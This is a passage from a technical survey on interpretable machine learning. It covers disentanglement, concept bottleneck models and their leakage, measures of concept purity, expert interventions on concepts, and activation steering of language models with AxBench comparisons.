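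Marconato and colleagues prove that D1 is equivalent to disentanglement. D2 is an extra requirement, so a representation can be perfectly disentangled and still be unreadable. The following two units depend only on an object's size:

| Size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Unit B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Both meet D1 and keep all the information about size. But only A meets D2, because B's values don't follow the order of the sizes. When B falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the object has grown from size 2 to size 4, but when B falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the object has shrunk from size 2 to size 1. B's correlation with size is only about −0.2, so a person looking for a simple match might not notice that B represents size.

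Milder scrambling occurs in practice. In the ordinary VAE that Burgess and colleagues trained on images of blobs, a small change to a latent number sometimes made the blob jump to a different place, whereas in the β-VAE it moved the blob only slightly.

D2 doesn't suit every factor, though. Shapes have no natural order, and hue is circular, so any scale for it must break somewhere, perhaps between two nearly identical reds. Marconato and colleagues allow the condition to vary with the application. They also apply the two conditions directly to a person's own concepts, which need not match the generative factors.

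Leakage can violate D1 even in a model trained on concept labels, for instance if a bottleneck's "size" unit also contains information about position.

### A direct comparison

In *Is Disentanglement All You Need?*, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021) compared concept-based and disentanglement approaches on dSprites and shapes3D, a set of images of coloured three-dimensional objects in a room. They argue that labels in disentanglement research are usually concept labels in practice, because annotators record the factors they perceive rather than those that produced the data.

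The main comparison was between concept bottleneck models and a weakly supervised VAE trained on pairs of pictures that differ in only a few factors. Both needed labels for almost 40% of the training pictures to exceed 60% average accuracy on the concepts. The bottleneck models made better use of labels overall, probably because they are trained directly to predict concepts.

The 40% figure is not a general rule. In a later test on dSprites, *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) found that a bottleneck and a VAE with concept labels both matched the true factors very well when 1% of the training pictures (about 5,900) were labelled. The two papers used different networks and measures.

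Kazhdan and colleagues also tested CME, a post-hoc method that extracts concepts from a trained classifier, using only 500 labelled pictures. It detected a concept well when the classifier's task depended on it, and less well as the dependence weakened. This makes sense, because a classifier trained to recognise hearts can do so without keeping information about their position. CME still predicted the task labels accurately in every case, so high task accuracy did not show that it had correctly extracted the concepts the task depended on less.

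The VAE had a different problem with what Kazhdan and colleagues call "loud" concepts, which change the picture a lot. Moving a white square of 10 by 10 pixels 10 pixels sideways on a black background changes 200 pixels, while shrinking it to 9 by 9 changes only 19. Because a VAE has to redraw the picture, training favours position over size. When position varied a lot, the VAE learned the three other concepts much less well, while bottlenecks were far less affected.

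How much a concept changes an image's pixels has nothing to do with how important it is. A small tumour on a scan, for example, might change very few pixels. A colour concept can also change the pixels more or less depending on which colours it includes, which Kazhdan and colleagues consider a fairness problem.

The artificial images favour disentanglement in one respect, because their concepts are the same as their generative factors. Real photographs rarely come with a list of their generative factors.

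### GlanceNets

GlanceNets combine a VAE with a concept bottleneck. Their encoder produces two groups of latent variables. The first group represents named concepts, and a linear layer predicts the output from these alone. The second group holds whatever else the decoder needs to reconstruct the picture, such as background details, so that this information doesn't have to be stored in the concepts. Training rewards accurate reconstructions, correct predictions and concept values that match people's labels, and it penalises the amount of information in the latent variables, as a β-VAE does.

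Marconato and colleagues compared GlanceNets with bottlenecks on dSprites, images of objects held by a robot arm, and celebrity photographs. They labelled between 1% and 100% of the training images. To measure alignment, they fitted a linear formula to predict each factor from the units, then checked whether most of the weight fell on a few units.

GlanceNets had better alignment in 13 of 15 comparisons and similar accuracy in 14. The improvement in alignment was up to 15% on dSprites and almost 8% on the fully labelled celebrity photographs. However, the celebrity test used only 10 of the 40 available attributes, chosen because bottlenecks could learn them well, so it doesn't show how either model handles harder concepts.

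GlanceNets can also reject a picture as unfamiliar if its latent numbers lie far from those of every known class or if the decoder redraws it badly. In one test, Marconato and colleagues trained models on the concepts "4" and "5", using only pictures of those digits, and then checked whether the concept values could be used to predict whether other digits were odd or even. On a scale where 0% means guessing and 100% means perfect prediction, bottlenecks scored about 28% and GlanceNets about 2%.

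Almost all of this improvement came from rejection. GlanceNets rejected about 85% of the test pictures and gave them random answers. Without the rejection step, their score rose to about 30%, no better than the bottleneck's. In a similar test on dSprites, the version without rejection scored 98% and the bottleneck scored 80%. A disentangling penalty therefore does not reliably keep unwanted information out of concepts.

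### Building concepts from several factors

Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024), in *CoLiDR*, criticise GlanceNets for matching each concept to a single latent number. "Black hair" and "black beard" share a colour, and "black hair" and "wavy hair" both involve hair. If every concept has its own independent number, the model can't represent what these concepts have in common.

Their model, CoLiDR, puts another step between the factors and the concepts:

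1. A β-VAE learns latent numbers without concept labels, 64 of them for artificial images and 512 for photographs.
2. A small network transforms each number separately, and a linear layer combines the results into concepts that match people's labels.
3. A linear layer predicts the output from the labelled concepts.
4. Another part of the model reconstructs the latent numbers from the concepts, and training penalises any mismatch with the originals.

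Sinha and colleagues compared it with a bottleneck and a GlanceNet. Shapes3D and dSprites contain artificial images, while Animals with Attributes contains 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. Each cell gives the output accuracy, then the concept error, which is comparable only within a row.

| Images | Bottleneck | GlanceNet | CoLiDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 92.4% / 0.068 | 93.1% / 0.070 | 92.9% / 0.069 |
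| Shapes3D | 91.3% / 0.091 | 91.5% / 0.091 | 91.6% / 0.091 |
| Celebrity faces | 82.8% / 0.038 | 81.4% / 0.038 | 82.8% / 0.038 |
| Animals with Attributes | 53.1% / 0.33 | 51.7% / 0.44 | 52.1% / 0.36 |

The differences on the first three collections are small, but on the animals the plain bottleneck was best on both measures. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the VAE did not separate the factors well there because there are fewer photographs and their backgrounds are cluttered. Faces are easier because they are all centred in the picture.

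CoLiDR located concepts better than the bottleneck did. For simple facial attributes, heatmaps for its two most important latent numbers overlapped the correct area with a score of 0.74, compared with 0.31 for the bottleneck's. (The score is the shared area divided by the total area the two regions cover.) As with any heatmap, though, this overlap doesn't prove that a unit responds to hair colour rather than hair texture.

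The extra step also creates more units that need explaining. The latent numbers used to compute "wavy hair" have no names, so a person would have to work out what they represent to understand how the model builds the concept. Someone who only needs to read or correct "wavy hair" gains little from them.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues instead use disentanglement to explain an existing classifier. Their system, DISSECT, learns several ways of changing a picture that raise or lower the classifier's score. A second network compares the pictures before and after a change and guesses which change the system made, so training favours changes that look different from one another. For a skin cancer classifier, one series of pictures might show a lesion's border becoming jagged, while another adds a surgeon's pen marks. The second series would show that the classifier relies on something it should ignore.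 No one has to think of "pen marks" in advance, but a person still has to look at each series and name it.

### Learning concepts from causal representations

Causal representation learning offers stronger guarantees than ordinary disentanglement. It assumes that hidden causal variables produced the data and uses additional information, such as the order of video frames or the effects of interventions, to recover them. Unlike the standard VAE, it allows the variables to influence each other. Most methods guarantee that each learned unit corresponds to one true variable, but the units may be in any order and on any scale.

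*Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) uses a small set of concept labels to resolve this remaining ambiguity. For each concept, the method fits a formula that predicts the labels from all the units, with a penalty that pushes the weights of irrelevant units to zero. It then matches concepts to units to maximize the total weight of the matched pairs. The formula can be curved, which allows for units with unusual scales. For unit B in the table above, one labelled picture of each size would be enough to decode the scrambled scale, because each value stands for only one size.

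The method therefore separates the factors mostly with unlabelled data, and uses the labels to name and scale them. For linear formulas, Fokkema and colleagues prove a limit on the error that shrinks with the square root of the number of labelled examples, so four times as many labels halve the limit. Adding more concepts raises it only slowly.

However, the proof relies on demanding assumptions. The causal method must have separated the variables perfectly, and in the simplest case, the correlation between any two units must be below 1/14 (about 0.07). The correlation between red wings and black bodies could easily be higher. Fokkema and colleagues report good results in experiments where the separation was imperfect, so the method may work in more cases than the proof covers.

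Recovering every causal variable may also be unnecessary. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, aim to recover only the concepts that someone cares about. They represent a simple concept as a direction a in a latent space. A picture Z has the concept to degree b if

a · Z = b.

For "red", b could be the intensity of the colour. The method compares a general collection of pictures with collections selected for particular concepts, such as pictures of dark red objects or small objects. Under certain conditions, n simple concepts require only n + 2 collections, whereas most earlier guarantees required about as many collections as latent dimensions. For 5 concepts in a space with 100 dimensions, that means 7 collections instead of about 100.

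The learned values match the true ones except for their order, scale and starting point. A change of scale may reverse a concept's direction but can't otherwise rearrange its values, so the result meets both D1 and D2 for the chosen concepts. The guarantee assumes that each selected collection differs from the general one only because of the selection. If someone took the pictures of red objects with a different camera, the direction for "red" might partly represent the camera.

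## Testing whether a concept carries only what its name says

A unit in a concept layer can predict its own concept correctly every time and still carry information about something else. Developers usually check the layer by comparing its values with people's labels, which can miss this extra information.

Suppose a unit named "striped" gives the following scores, and each of the four cases is equally common:

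| | Bird on the left of the picture | Bird on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Striped | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Plain | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Any cut-off between 0.10 and 0.90 separates striped birds from plain ones perfectly, so the unit gets a perfect AUROC. But each score also reveals where the bird is. For striped birds, a final layer could compute 100 × (score − 0.925), which gives −2.5 for a score of 0.90 and 2.5 for a score of 0.95. A sigmoid turns these into probabilities of about 8% and 92%. If photographs of one striped species usually show the bird on the right, the model could identify the species by the bird's position. A person reading the explanation would probably take the difference between "striped: 0.90" and "striped: 0.95" as a trivial change in confidence.

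*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines a representation as sufficient if it keeps all the information about a variable, and minimal if it contains only that information. Accuracy on concept labels tests whether a unit is sufficient, but not whether it is minimal.

### Defining and demonstrating leakage

Leakage is the extra accuracy that a predictor gains from information the concepts should not hold. To measure it, Marconato and colleagues choose a label that depends only on things outside the named concepts. They compare the best predictor given the concept values with the best one given no input, using the average log-likelihood, which rewards confident correct answers. In the example above, guesses about the bird's side are right half the time without the score and always right with it. The leakage is one bit per picture, the most that a yes/no question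 allows.

When Marconato and colleagues tested GlanceNets on dSprites, they also measured leakage in an ordinary concept bottleneck model. They trained its concept units on shape, size and rotation, with every training picture labelled. The shapes in these pictures varied in all three respects but stayed close to the centre. Then they moved the shapes around and trained a linear classifier to decide, from the concept units alone, whether a shape was near one corner. The classifier was right 90% of the time, which corresponds to a leakage score of 80%.

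More labels of the same kind would not have helped, because training never required the units to stay the same when a shape moved. The experiment used unfamiliar pictures, but leakage also occurs on familiar ones. Marconato and colleagues discuss a model that has to tell cats from dogs using only "tail" and "fur". Cats and dogs have both features, so the true concepts are useless for the task, but continuous scores for them can contain clues about the species.

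Knab and colleagues distinguish leakage from reasoning shortcuts, in which a symbol has the wrong meaning rather than an extra one.

### Causes of leakage

The most basic reason a concept carries more than its name says is that the list of concepts is incomplete. A list is complete if the picture adds no information about the output once you know all the concept values. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts. If training leads the "grade" unit to carry clues about spread, a doctor who corrects the grade may change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

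One can test whether a concept list is complete by training a predictor on the true concept values. With the full lists, Parisini and colleagues got almost 100% accuracy on birds and skin lesions. With 22 of the 112 bird attributes, accuracy fell to 83.6%, and with 10 of the 18 skin concepts it fell to 84.0%. They then trained bottleneck models on complete and incomplete lists from five datasets, and found more leakage with the incomplete list in 14 of 15 comparisons. When training put little weight on concept errors, the models with incomplete lists were about as accurate as the others, so their accuracy did not reveal that concepts were missing.

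A final layer that is too simple has a similar effect. A weighted sum cannot compute whether exactly one of two concepts is present, so training may encode the answer in the concept values instead. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage in seven of nine comparisons when a linear final layer had to learn a nonlinear task.

Soft values, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, leave room for the extra information. Logits, the unbounded scores that a model computes before converting them to that range, leave even more. In the experiments, raising the weight λ on concept errors reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and more remained with logits. Very high weights caused other problems. On one synthetic dataset, only three of five training runs exceeded 90% output accuracy at λ = 10 or more.

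Joint training also encourages leakage, but it is less clear how much sequential training helps. Knab and colleagues write that sequential training can reduce leakage, while Parisini and colleagues cite evidence that it leaks about as much as joint training. In sequential training, the output error can't add extra information to the concepts, but the final layer can still learn to use any extra information they already contain.

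### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to round every concept's value to 0 or 1, which gives "hard" concepts. In the striped example, 0.90 and 0.95 both become 1, so the value no longer encodes the bird's position.

Parisini and colleagues treat hard models as free of leakage by construction. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that hard concepts can also leak, though less. For example, if a detector makes most of its mistakes on birds on the left, even its yes/no values contain some information about position. But in Parisini and colleagues' hard models, the final layer learns from true concept values, so it never learns to exploit those mistakes.

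Rounding also discards the model's uncertainty about each concept. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that checks Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. A board is valid only if all 27 are true. If each detector is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, the model rejects 1 − 0.99²⁷, or about 24%, of valid boards. With soft values, it could at least flag the uncertain concepts for a person to check.

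If the list is incomplete, hard concepts can also make the model much less accurate. Adding concepts is the most direct solution, but every new concept needs its own labels, and a very long list is difficult to inspect.

Another option is a side channel, a set of unnamed units that carry whatever the concepts leave out. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary when concepts are incomplete. Such leakage is "benign" if the representation keeps the missing information and each concept's information stays in a known place, where a person can change it. To encourage benign leakage, training adds a penalty for wrong outputs when all the concepts have their true values.

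Espinosa Zarlenga tested the idea on birds, using a model with 22 concepts, a side channel of 500 unnamed units and an extra penalty. It identified 73.31% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.61% for an independently trained bottleneck without the channel. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, with AUROCs of 93.65% and 93.90%. On average, they shared 4.31 of their five most heavily weighted units for a species. Two bottlenecks trained from different random seeds shared 4.45, while the bottleneck and a side-channel model without the penalty shared only 2.01.

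This is good evidence that the model uses its concepts sensibly, but not that they explain most of its decisions. A list of the five largest weights leaves out the combined effect of 500 smaller ones. The 26-point gain in accuracy also suggests how much of the model's success depends on information that the 22 names don't cover. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage would be less accurate and explain no more. Parisini and colleagues are stricter, concluding that the data don't suit a concept-based model if nobody can supply the missing concepts.

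The choice depends on what people need from the explanation. A partial explanation may be enough for a birdwatcher, but a doctor who has to know every reason for a recommendation needs the stricter standard. In either case, the developer should disclose the side channel.

Concept embedding models represent each concept by a vector rather than one number, which leaves room for extra information that is harder to see. Parisini and colleagues report that removing up to 90% of the bird concepts left such a model's accuracy essentially unchanged. That would be very surprising if the model's accuracy depended on the named concepts.

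Some models instead represent how concepts depend on one another, for example by predicting them in sequence, so that the value for "black body" can depend on the value for "red wing". This reduces the need for one concept's value to carry hidden information about another. It requires more computation, and by itself it doesn't stop concepts from carrying extra information about the output.

### Checking where a detector looks

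A detector can also match its labels by using the wrong part of the picture. Koh and colleagues' bird labels encourage this because every photograph of a species gets the same labels. If leaves hide a crow's wings, a detector can match the label "black wings" only by using something else in the photograph.

One test is to draw a saliency map for the concept's score instead of the species' score. Espinosa Zarlenga reports that *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* did this and found that accurate concept predictors don't necessarily rely only on features of their own concept. Later work by Raman and colleagues found that soft concept values may depend on parts of the input outside the concept's location. A map that highlights the background is a warning sign, but one that highlights the wing is less informative because saliency maps don't show which property of the highlighted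 region matters.

Editing the picture is a more direct test. Covering the wing should change the "red wing" score, but replacing the reeds behind the bird should not. The edits need to look realistic because units can behave oddly on unfamiliar pictures, as the dSprites experiment showed.

Artificial data make this test easier. Skirzyński and colleagues provide pictures of 7,680 robots that differ in nine yes/no body features, such as head shape and whether they have knees. A researcher can lower the resolution until neither people nor machines can detect the knees. If a detector still predicts knees better than it could by guessing from how common they are, it must be using other parts of the robot.

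Some newer bottlenecks tie each concept to particular pixels, patches or objects. This shows where a concept's value came from, but a value from the right patch can still carry information about it beyond what the concept names.

### Measures of leakage and purity

*Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023) introduced an early measure, the Oracle Impurity Score. For every pair of concepts, the method trains a small network to predict one concept's label from the other concept's unit. The results form a "purity matrix", and the score is the overall difference between this matrix and the one computed from the true labels. This comparison matters because red wings and black bodies, for example, may really occur together, and a unit shouldn't be penalised for that. But 112 concepts require 12,432 of these networks, and randomness in their training makes the score vary.

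Parisini and colleagues replace the networks with mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

where ĉᵢ is the unit's value, cᵢ the true label, y the output label and H(y) the uncertainty about y. If y is the bird's side in the striped example, H(y) is 1 bit. The unit provides 1 bit about the side and the true label provides 0, so CTL is 1, the maximum. A companion score, interconcept leakage (ICL), measures how much more strongly two units are related than their true labels are.

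Parisini and colleagues tested the scores on pairs of models with almost the same accuracy. Each cell gives the less leaky model first. The last column shows how much worse each model's final layer does on true concept values than a final layer trained on those values. A large gap suggests that the model's layer relies on information that the true values don't contain.

| Data and models | Concept accuracy | Output accuracy | Accuracy lost on true values |
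|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic table: soft values / logits | 99.3% / 99.5% | 99.0% / 99.1% | 0 / 30.1 points |
| dSprites: logits, λ = 5 / 0.5 | 99.3% / 99.2% | 96.5% / 96.5% | 0 / 13.9 points |
| 3D shapes: soft values, λ = 0.1 / 0.01 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0 / 67.4 points |

The third pair is the clearest case against relying on accuracy. Both models appear perfect, but one loses two thirds of its accuracy when it receives the correct concepts. CTL and ICL identified the leakier model in all three pairs, but the Oracle Impurity Score varied too much to tell which one it was.

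Across eight datasets, CTL's correlation with this loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. On birds it was 0.72, compared with 0.67 for ICL and 0.44 for the Oracle Impurity Score. On skin lesions, the three correlations were 0.49, 0.41 and −0.06. Parisini and colleagues write that both of their scores systematically beat the Oracle Impurity Score, but ICL's correlation was slightly lower on three of the eight datasets. The comparison also uses an imperfect standard, since they warn that a model can do well on true concept values and still leak.

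Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure against leakage that they had created themselves. It asks how much the predicted concepts reveal about the output to someone who already knows all the true concepts:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Each term is estimated by training a classifier. The test used artificial concept values with 30 levels of leakage and averaged five runs at each level. The estimates followed the true trend in nearly all settings, but their stability depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity, so a small value from a single run is weak evidence for or against leakage.

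*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a simpler score for the whole bottleneck. It ranks the concepts from weakest to strongest correlation between their true values and the output, then adds up the cases where the learned concepts predict the output better than their true values do. In one example, a model that predicts "male" stores the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

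### Where the measures disagree

These measures can give different results because they define extra information differently. Suppose the "striped" unit also reveals whether a bird has red wings, and "red wing" is another concept on the list. CTL rises if red wings help to identify the species. Makonnen and colleagues' measure doesn't, because it is calculated with the true value of "red wing" already known. One model can also have a lower CTL but a higher ICL than another, in which case Parisini and colleagues' criterion doesn't rank the two.

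For hard models, CTL and ICL are close to zero, but the older Oracle Impurity Score is not. A related older score, the Niche Impurity Score, is meant to detect information spread over several units, but in Parisini and colleagues' tests it tended to be lower for models with more leakage.

Another disagreement is over whether side channels count as leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga counts them, but CTL examines only the named units, so a model could score zero on CTL while computing its output almost entirely from unnamed ones.

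All these measures also treat human labels as correct. If annotators often miss faint stripes that the detector finds, the detector's values may predict the species better than the labels do, and CTL will count this as leakage. Skirzyński and colleagues found that 72 of 123 papers on concept bottlenecks used the Caltech-UCSD bird dataset, whose labels are noisy and incomplete.

In their May 2026 survey, Knab and colleagues conclude that there is still no standard protocol for measuring leakage and grounding. A leakage score is therefore most useful for comparing models on the same data with the same measure, using a hard model as a reference.

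### An order of tests

The cheapest tests should come first, because their results affect how to interpret the later ones.

1. Check each concept against labels on new inputs. If a rare concept does badly, the name is already unreliable, even if the average over all concepts is high.
2. Check completeness by training a linear predictor and a more flexible one on the true concept values, and compare them with an ordinary network trained on the raw inputs. If both predictors do much worse than the network, the list is probably missing something. If only the linear one does, the final layer is too simple.
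3. Round the concept values and retrain the final layer on them. A large drop in output accuracy means that the model was using the exact scores. This could be leakage or legitimate use of uncertainty, so the next test has to distinguish them.
4. Try to predict something the concepts shouldn't reveal, such as position or which hospital took a scan. Compare a classifier that sees the concept values with one that sees the true labels, and include inputs unlike the training data. Leakage appears as extra accuracy for the first classifier.
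5. Calculate CTL and ICL for each concept, and Makonnen and colleagues' measure for the whole layer. A high CTL for one concept identifies a unit that people should not read at face value. If only the whole-layer measure is high, the extra information may be spread over several units.
6. Edit the input. If "red wing" changes with the background or stays high when the wing turns black, the detector is using the wrong evidence.
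7. If the model has a side channel, train a predictor on that channel alone. If it is nearly as accurate as the full model, the concepts may contribute very little to the output.

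## Changing a unit and reading the effect

Editing a photograph tests what a unit responds to, while setting the unit by hand, which researchers call an intervention, shows how its value affects the rest of the model. Interventions also let a person correct a wrong value and get a new answer without retraining the model. The kind of unit determines what the person can change.

| Unit | What a person can change | What the change affects |
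|---|---|---|
| Concept | Its value for one input | The output for that input |
| Prototype | The stored set, by removing, replacing or adding an example | Every input that resembles the example |
| Symbol | A fact or a rule | A fact affects one case, and a rule affects every case it covers |
| Topic | Its words, or whether it stays separate from another topic | The description of the whole collection |
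| Disentangled factor | One latent number, while the others stay fixed | The picture that the decoder draws |

A change can affect one photograph or all of them. In the driving example, the system gave "stop" a probability of 0.92, based on 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. If someone sets red_light to 0 for this photograph, "stop" falls to 0.2. Deleting red_light from the rule also gives 0.2 here, but the car will then ignore every other red light too.

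Changes to topics mostly affect how texts are described. If an analyst merges a shoreline topic with a wetland topic, a caption with a 30% share of shoreline and a 20% share of wetland now has a 50% share of the merged topic. No prediction changes unless another model uses the shares as input.

### Correcting a concept

Consider a small concept bottleneck model with two concepts, c₁ for "red wing" and c₂ for "yellow beak". It computes the probability of a red-winged blackbird as

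P = σ(2.0c₁ − 1.5c₂ − 0.2)

For one photograph, the detectors give 0.3 and 0.6. The sum is 0.6 − 0.9 − 0.2 = −0.5, and the probability is 0.38. A birdwatcher who can see a red wing sets c₁ to 1. The sum becomes 2.0 − 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.9, which raises the probability to 0.71.

Koh and colleagues ran the original experiments of this kind in 2020, simulating the expert by replacing predicted concept values with the dataset's labels. On the knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten clinical findings reduced the typical error in the arthritis grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, they corrected related attributes together, since a person who names the wing's colour answers every yes/no question about that colour. Accuracy improved substantially only after they had corrected several groups, partly because they chose the groups at random.

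Corrections worked best in independently trained models, whose final layer had learned from true concept values. In an x-ray model trained with very little weight on concept errors, correcting the concepts made the grades slightly worse. In some bird models, the final layer received unbounded scores and no particular score meant "yes", so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of each concept's training scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no". Using probabilities instead made corrections more effective but raised the species error from 19.9% to 22.4%.

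Koh and colleagues point out that the bird results are optimistic because the simulated expert never makes mistakes and all birds of a species have the same labels. They also did not test whether a radiologist working with the model does better than either alone.

### Which concepts to correct first

An expert's time is expensive, so the order of corrections matters. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compares several rules for choosing that order. One rule starts with the concept whose predicted value is closest to 0.5. Another estimates how much the output would change if the expert corrected a given concept. It computes the output with the concept set to 0 and then to 1, measures how far each result is from the current prediction, and averages the two distances, weighted by how likely each value is.

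These rules can select different concepts. In the example above, "yellow beak" is the more uncertain concept, at 0.6, so the uncertainty rule selects it first. But learning its true value would change the prediction by an expected 0.06 nats, compared with 0.09 for "red wing", so the expected-change rule selects "red wing" first.

On the bird data, the uncertainty rule halved the species error after 12 corrections, while random order needed 43. The advantage was smaller when Shin and colleagues corrected whole groups of attributes (7 of the 28 groups, compared with 11 for random order). On photographs of skin disease, the expected-change rule did best, but its lead over random order was also smaller. This rule has to run the final layer 226 times for 112 concepts, though that takes very little time compared with the doctor's work. Dividing a fixed number of corrections across many photographs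 so that difficult ones get more also worked better than giving each photograph the same number.

The order in which concepts are corrected cannot make up for missing concepts. With every concept corrected, the species error fell to zero, but the error on skin disease stayed at about 29%. In skin models trained sequentially or jointly, corrections increased the error, regardless of the rule used to select them. Shin and colleagues suspect that leakage and an incomplete concept list are to blame.

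Corrections can also do harm when experts follow the common practice of entering 0 for any concept they cannot see. When Shin and colleagues tested this on bird photographs whose concepts the model had already predicted perfectly, the error rose to more than seven times its original level. A black wing is still black when it is hidden, so experts need to be able to record "not visible" separately from "no".

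The other is to give every bird of a species the labels that most birds of that species have. Most photographs of black terns in the dataset show black underparts, but some show white ones. A model trained on the majority labels may recognise a black tern with white underparts only if its value for "black underparts" is wrong. If an expert corrects that value to match the photograph, the model can then misidentify the bird.

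Leakage also affects how many corrections a model needs. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a training penalty meant to keep extra information out of the concepts. The resulting models became more accurate with each group of concepts corrected. Models with hard yes/no concepts also reached high accuracy eventually, but started much lower and improved slowly at first.

### Passing a correction on

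An ordinary bottleneck treats each correction separately. When the birdwatcher sets "red wing" to 1, "yellow beak" stays at 0.6, even if birds with red wings rarely have yellow beaks. A model that predicts the concepts jointly can update the beak as well. Suppose it gives the same photograph these probabilities:

| | Yellow beak | No yellow beak |
|---|---|---|
| Red wing | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| No red wing | 0.54 | 0.16 |

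The separate values are still 0.3 and 0.6. But once the wing is known to be red, the probability of a yellow beak is 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.2. The sum becomes 2.0 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.5, and the probability of a red-winged blackbird rises to 0.82 instead of 0.71.

One correction can therefore replace several, but only if the learned relationships hold for the new photograph. In the hybrid model that grounds concepts in prototypes, this worked better on birds than on faces.

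### Models without a bottleneck

Some networks predict concepts as a second output alongside the species. Changing a predicted concept in these networks doesn't change the species prediction, because the network doesn't use one to compute the other. Changing a linear probe's score has no effect either, because the score only measures the activations. To intervene, someone has to change the activations.

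For a probe with direction w, the smallest change that moves its score from w · a to a target t is

a′ = a + (t − w · a) w / ‖w‖²

Suppose "red wing" has the direction (1, 0) and "black body" has (0.6, 0.8). Activations of (0.2, 0.5) give scores of 0.2 and 0.52. Raising "red wing" to 1 along its own direction changes the activations to (1, 0.5), which also raises "black body" to 1. Changing the activations to (1, −0.1) instead would keep "black body" at 0.52, but this is a larger change, and the network may never have produced such activations on a real photograph. Koh and colleagues described this problem when they wrote that, even with an accurate probe, it is unclear how to change one concept alone.

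A latent traversal changes one latent number step by step and leaves the classifier unchanged. Running the decoder's images through the classifier shows how its score changes as a bird gets redder or larger. But the traversal doesn't establish that the encoder would assign the same number to a real bird of that colour.

With DISSECT, a system that Ghandeharioun and colleagues built to explain classifiers, the user instead starts by choosing a target score and one of K "knobs". The system then redraws the picture so that the classifier gives roughly that score. Training ties every knob to the score, so the score is expected to rise, and the useful information is how the picture changes along the way.

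### Steering a language model

In a language model, people can intervene by adding a concept's direction to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces a list of activations h for every token. Steering replaces h with

h + αw

where w is the concept's direction and α sets the strength. If texts about baseball average (3, 1) and other texts average (1, 1), then w = (1, 0) and α = 2 moves the average ordinary text to the baseball average. A larger α overshoots, and the text eventually becomes repetitive or stops answering the question.

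With a sparse autoencoder, the usual method is to set one feature's value z to α and rebuild the activations. Jørgensen and Hansen also add back the part of the activations that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Everything else then cancels, leaving

h + (α − z)d

where d is the feature's direction in the decoder. So this is also a way of adding a direction, with an amount that depends on how active the feature already was.

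### AxBench and later results

Wu and colleagues built AxBench in 2025 to compare steering methods with asking the model to include a concept. For each of 500 concepts, they gave the model ten ordinary instructions, using five to choose the steering strength and five for the test. A language model gave each answer three marks from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, so marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0.

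Prompting scored an average of 0.894 across four settings with two sizes of the model Gemma 2. The best steering method, ReFT-r1, scored 0.543. It uses labelled examples to learn a direction that both detects the concept and makes suitable answers more likely. Difference-in-means scored 0.239 and sparse autoencoders scored 0.165.

Linear probes were among the best detectors, with an AUROC of 0.940, but among the worst at steering, with a score of 0.098. One likely reason is that a good detector also has to cancel noise. Suppose a concept raises only the first of two activations, and the same random noise affects both. Subtracting the second activation from the first removes the noise, so the best direction for detection is (1, −1). But steering by adding (1, −1) also lowers the second activation, which the concept does not affect.

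*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) changes part of this conclusion. To measure how a prompt affects activations, Heyman and Vandeputte ran a model on the same answer with and without an instruction to behave in a certain way, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount at every token. They therefore trained a method that sets the steering strength for each token and imitates the prompt's effect in every layer.

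In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) instead add a vector only at a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt, and learn its strength together with its direction. The table gives scores for AxBench concepts from layer 20 of the larger Gemma 2 model.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating a prompt in all layers (Heyman and Vandeputte) | 1.120 |
| Prompting | 1.075 |
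| Vector at a few prompt tokens (Bao and colleagues) | 0.905 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 |
| Sparse autoencoder, with better feature selection | 0.546 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder, original test | 0.191 |
| Linear probe | 0.108 |

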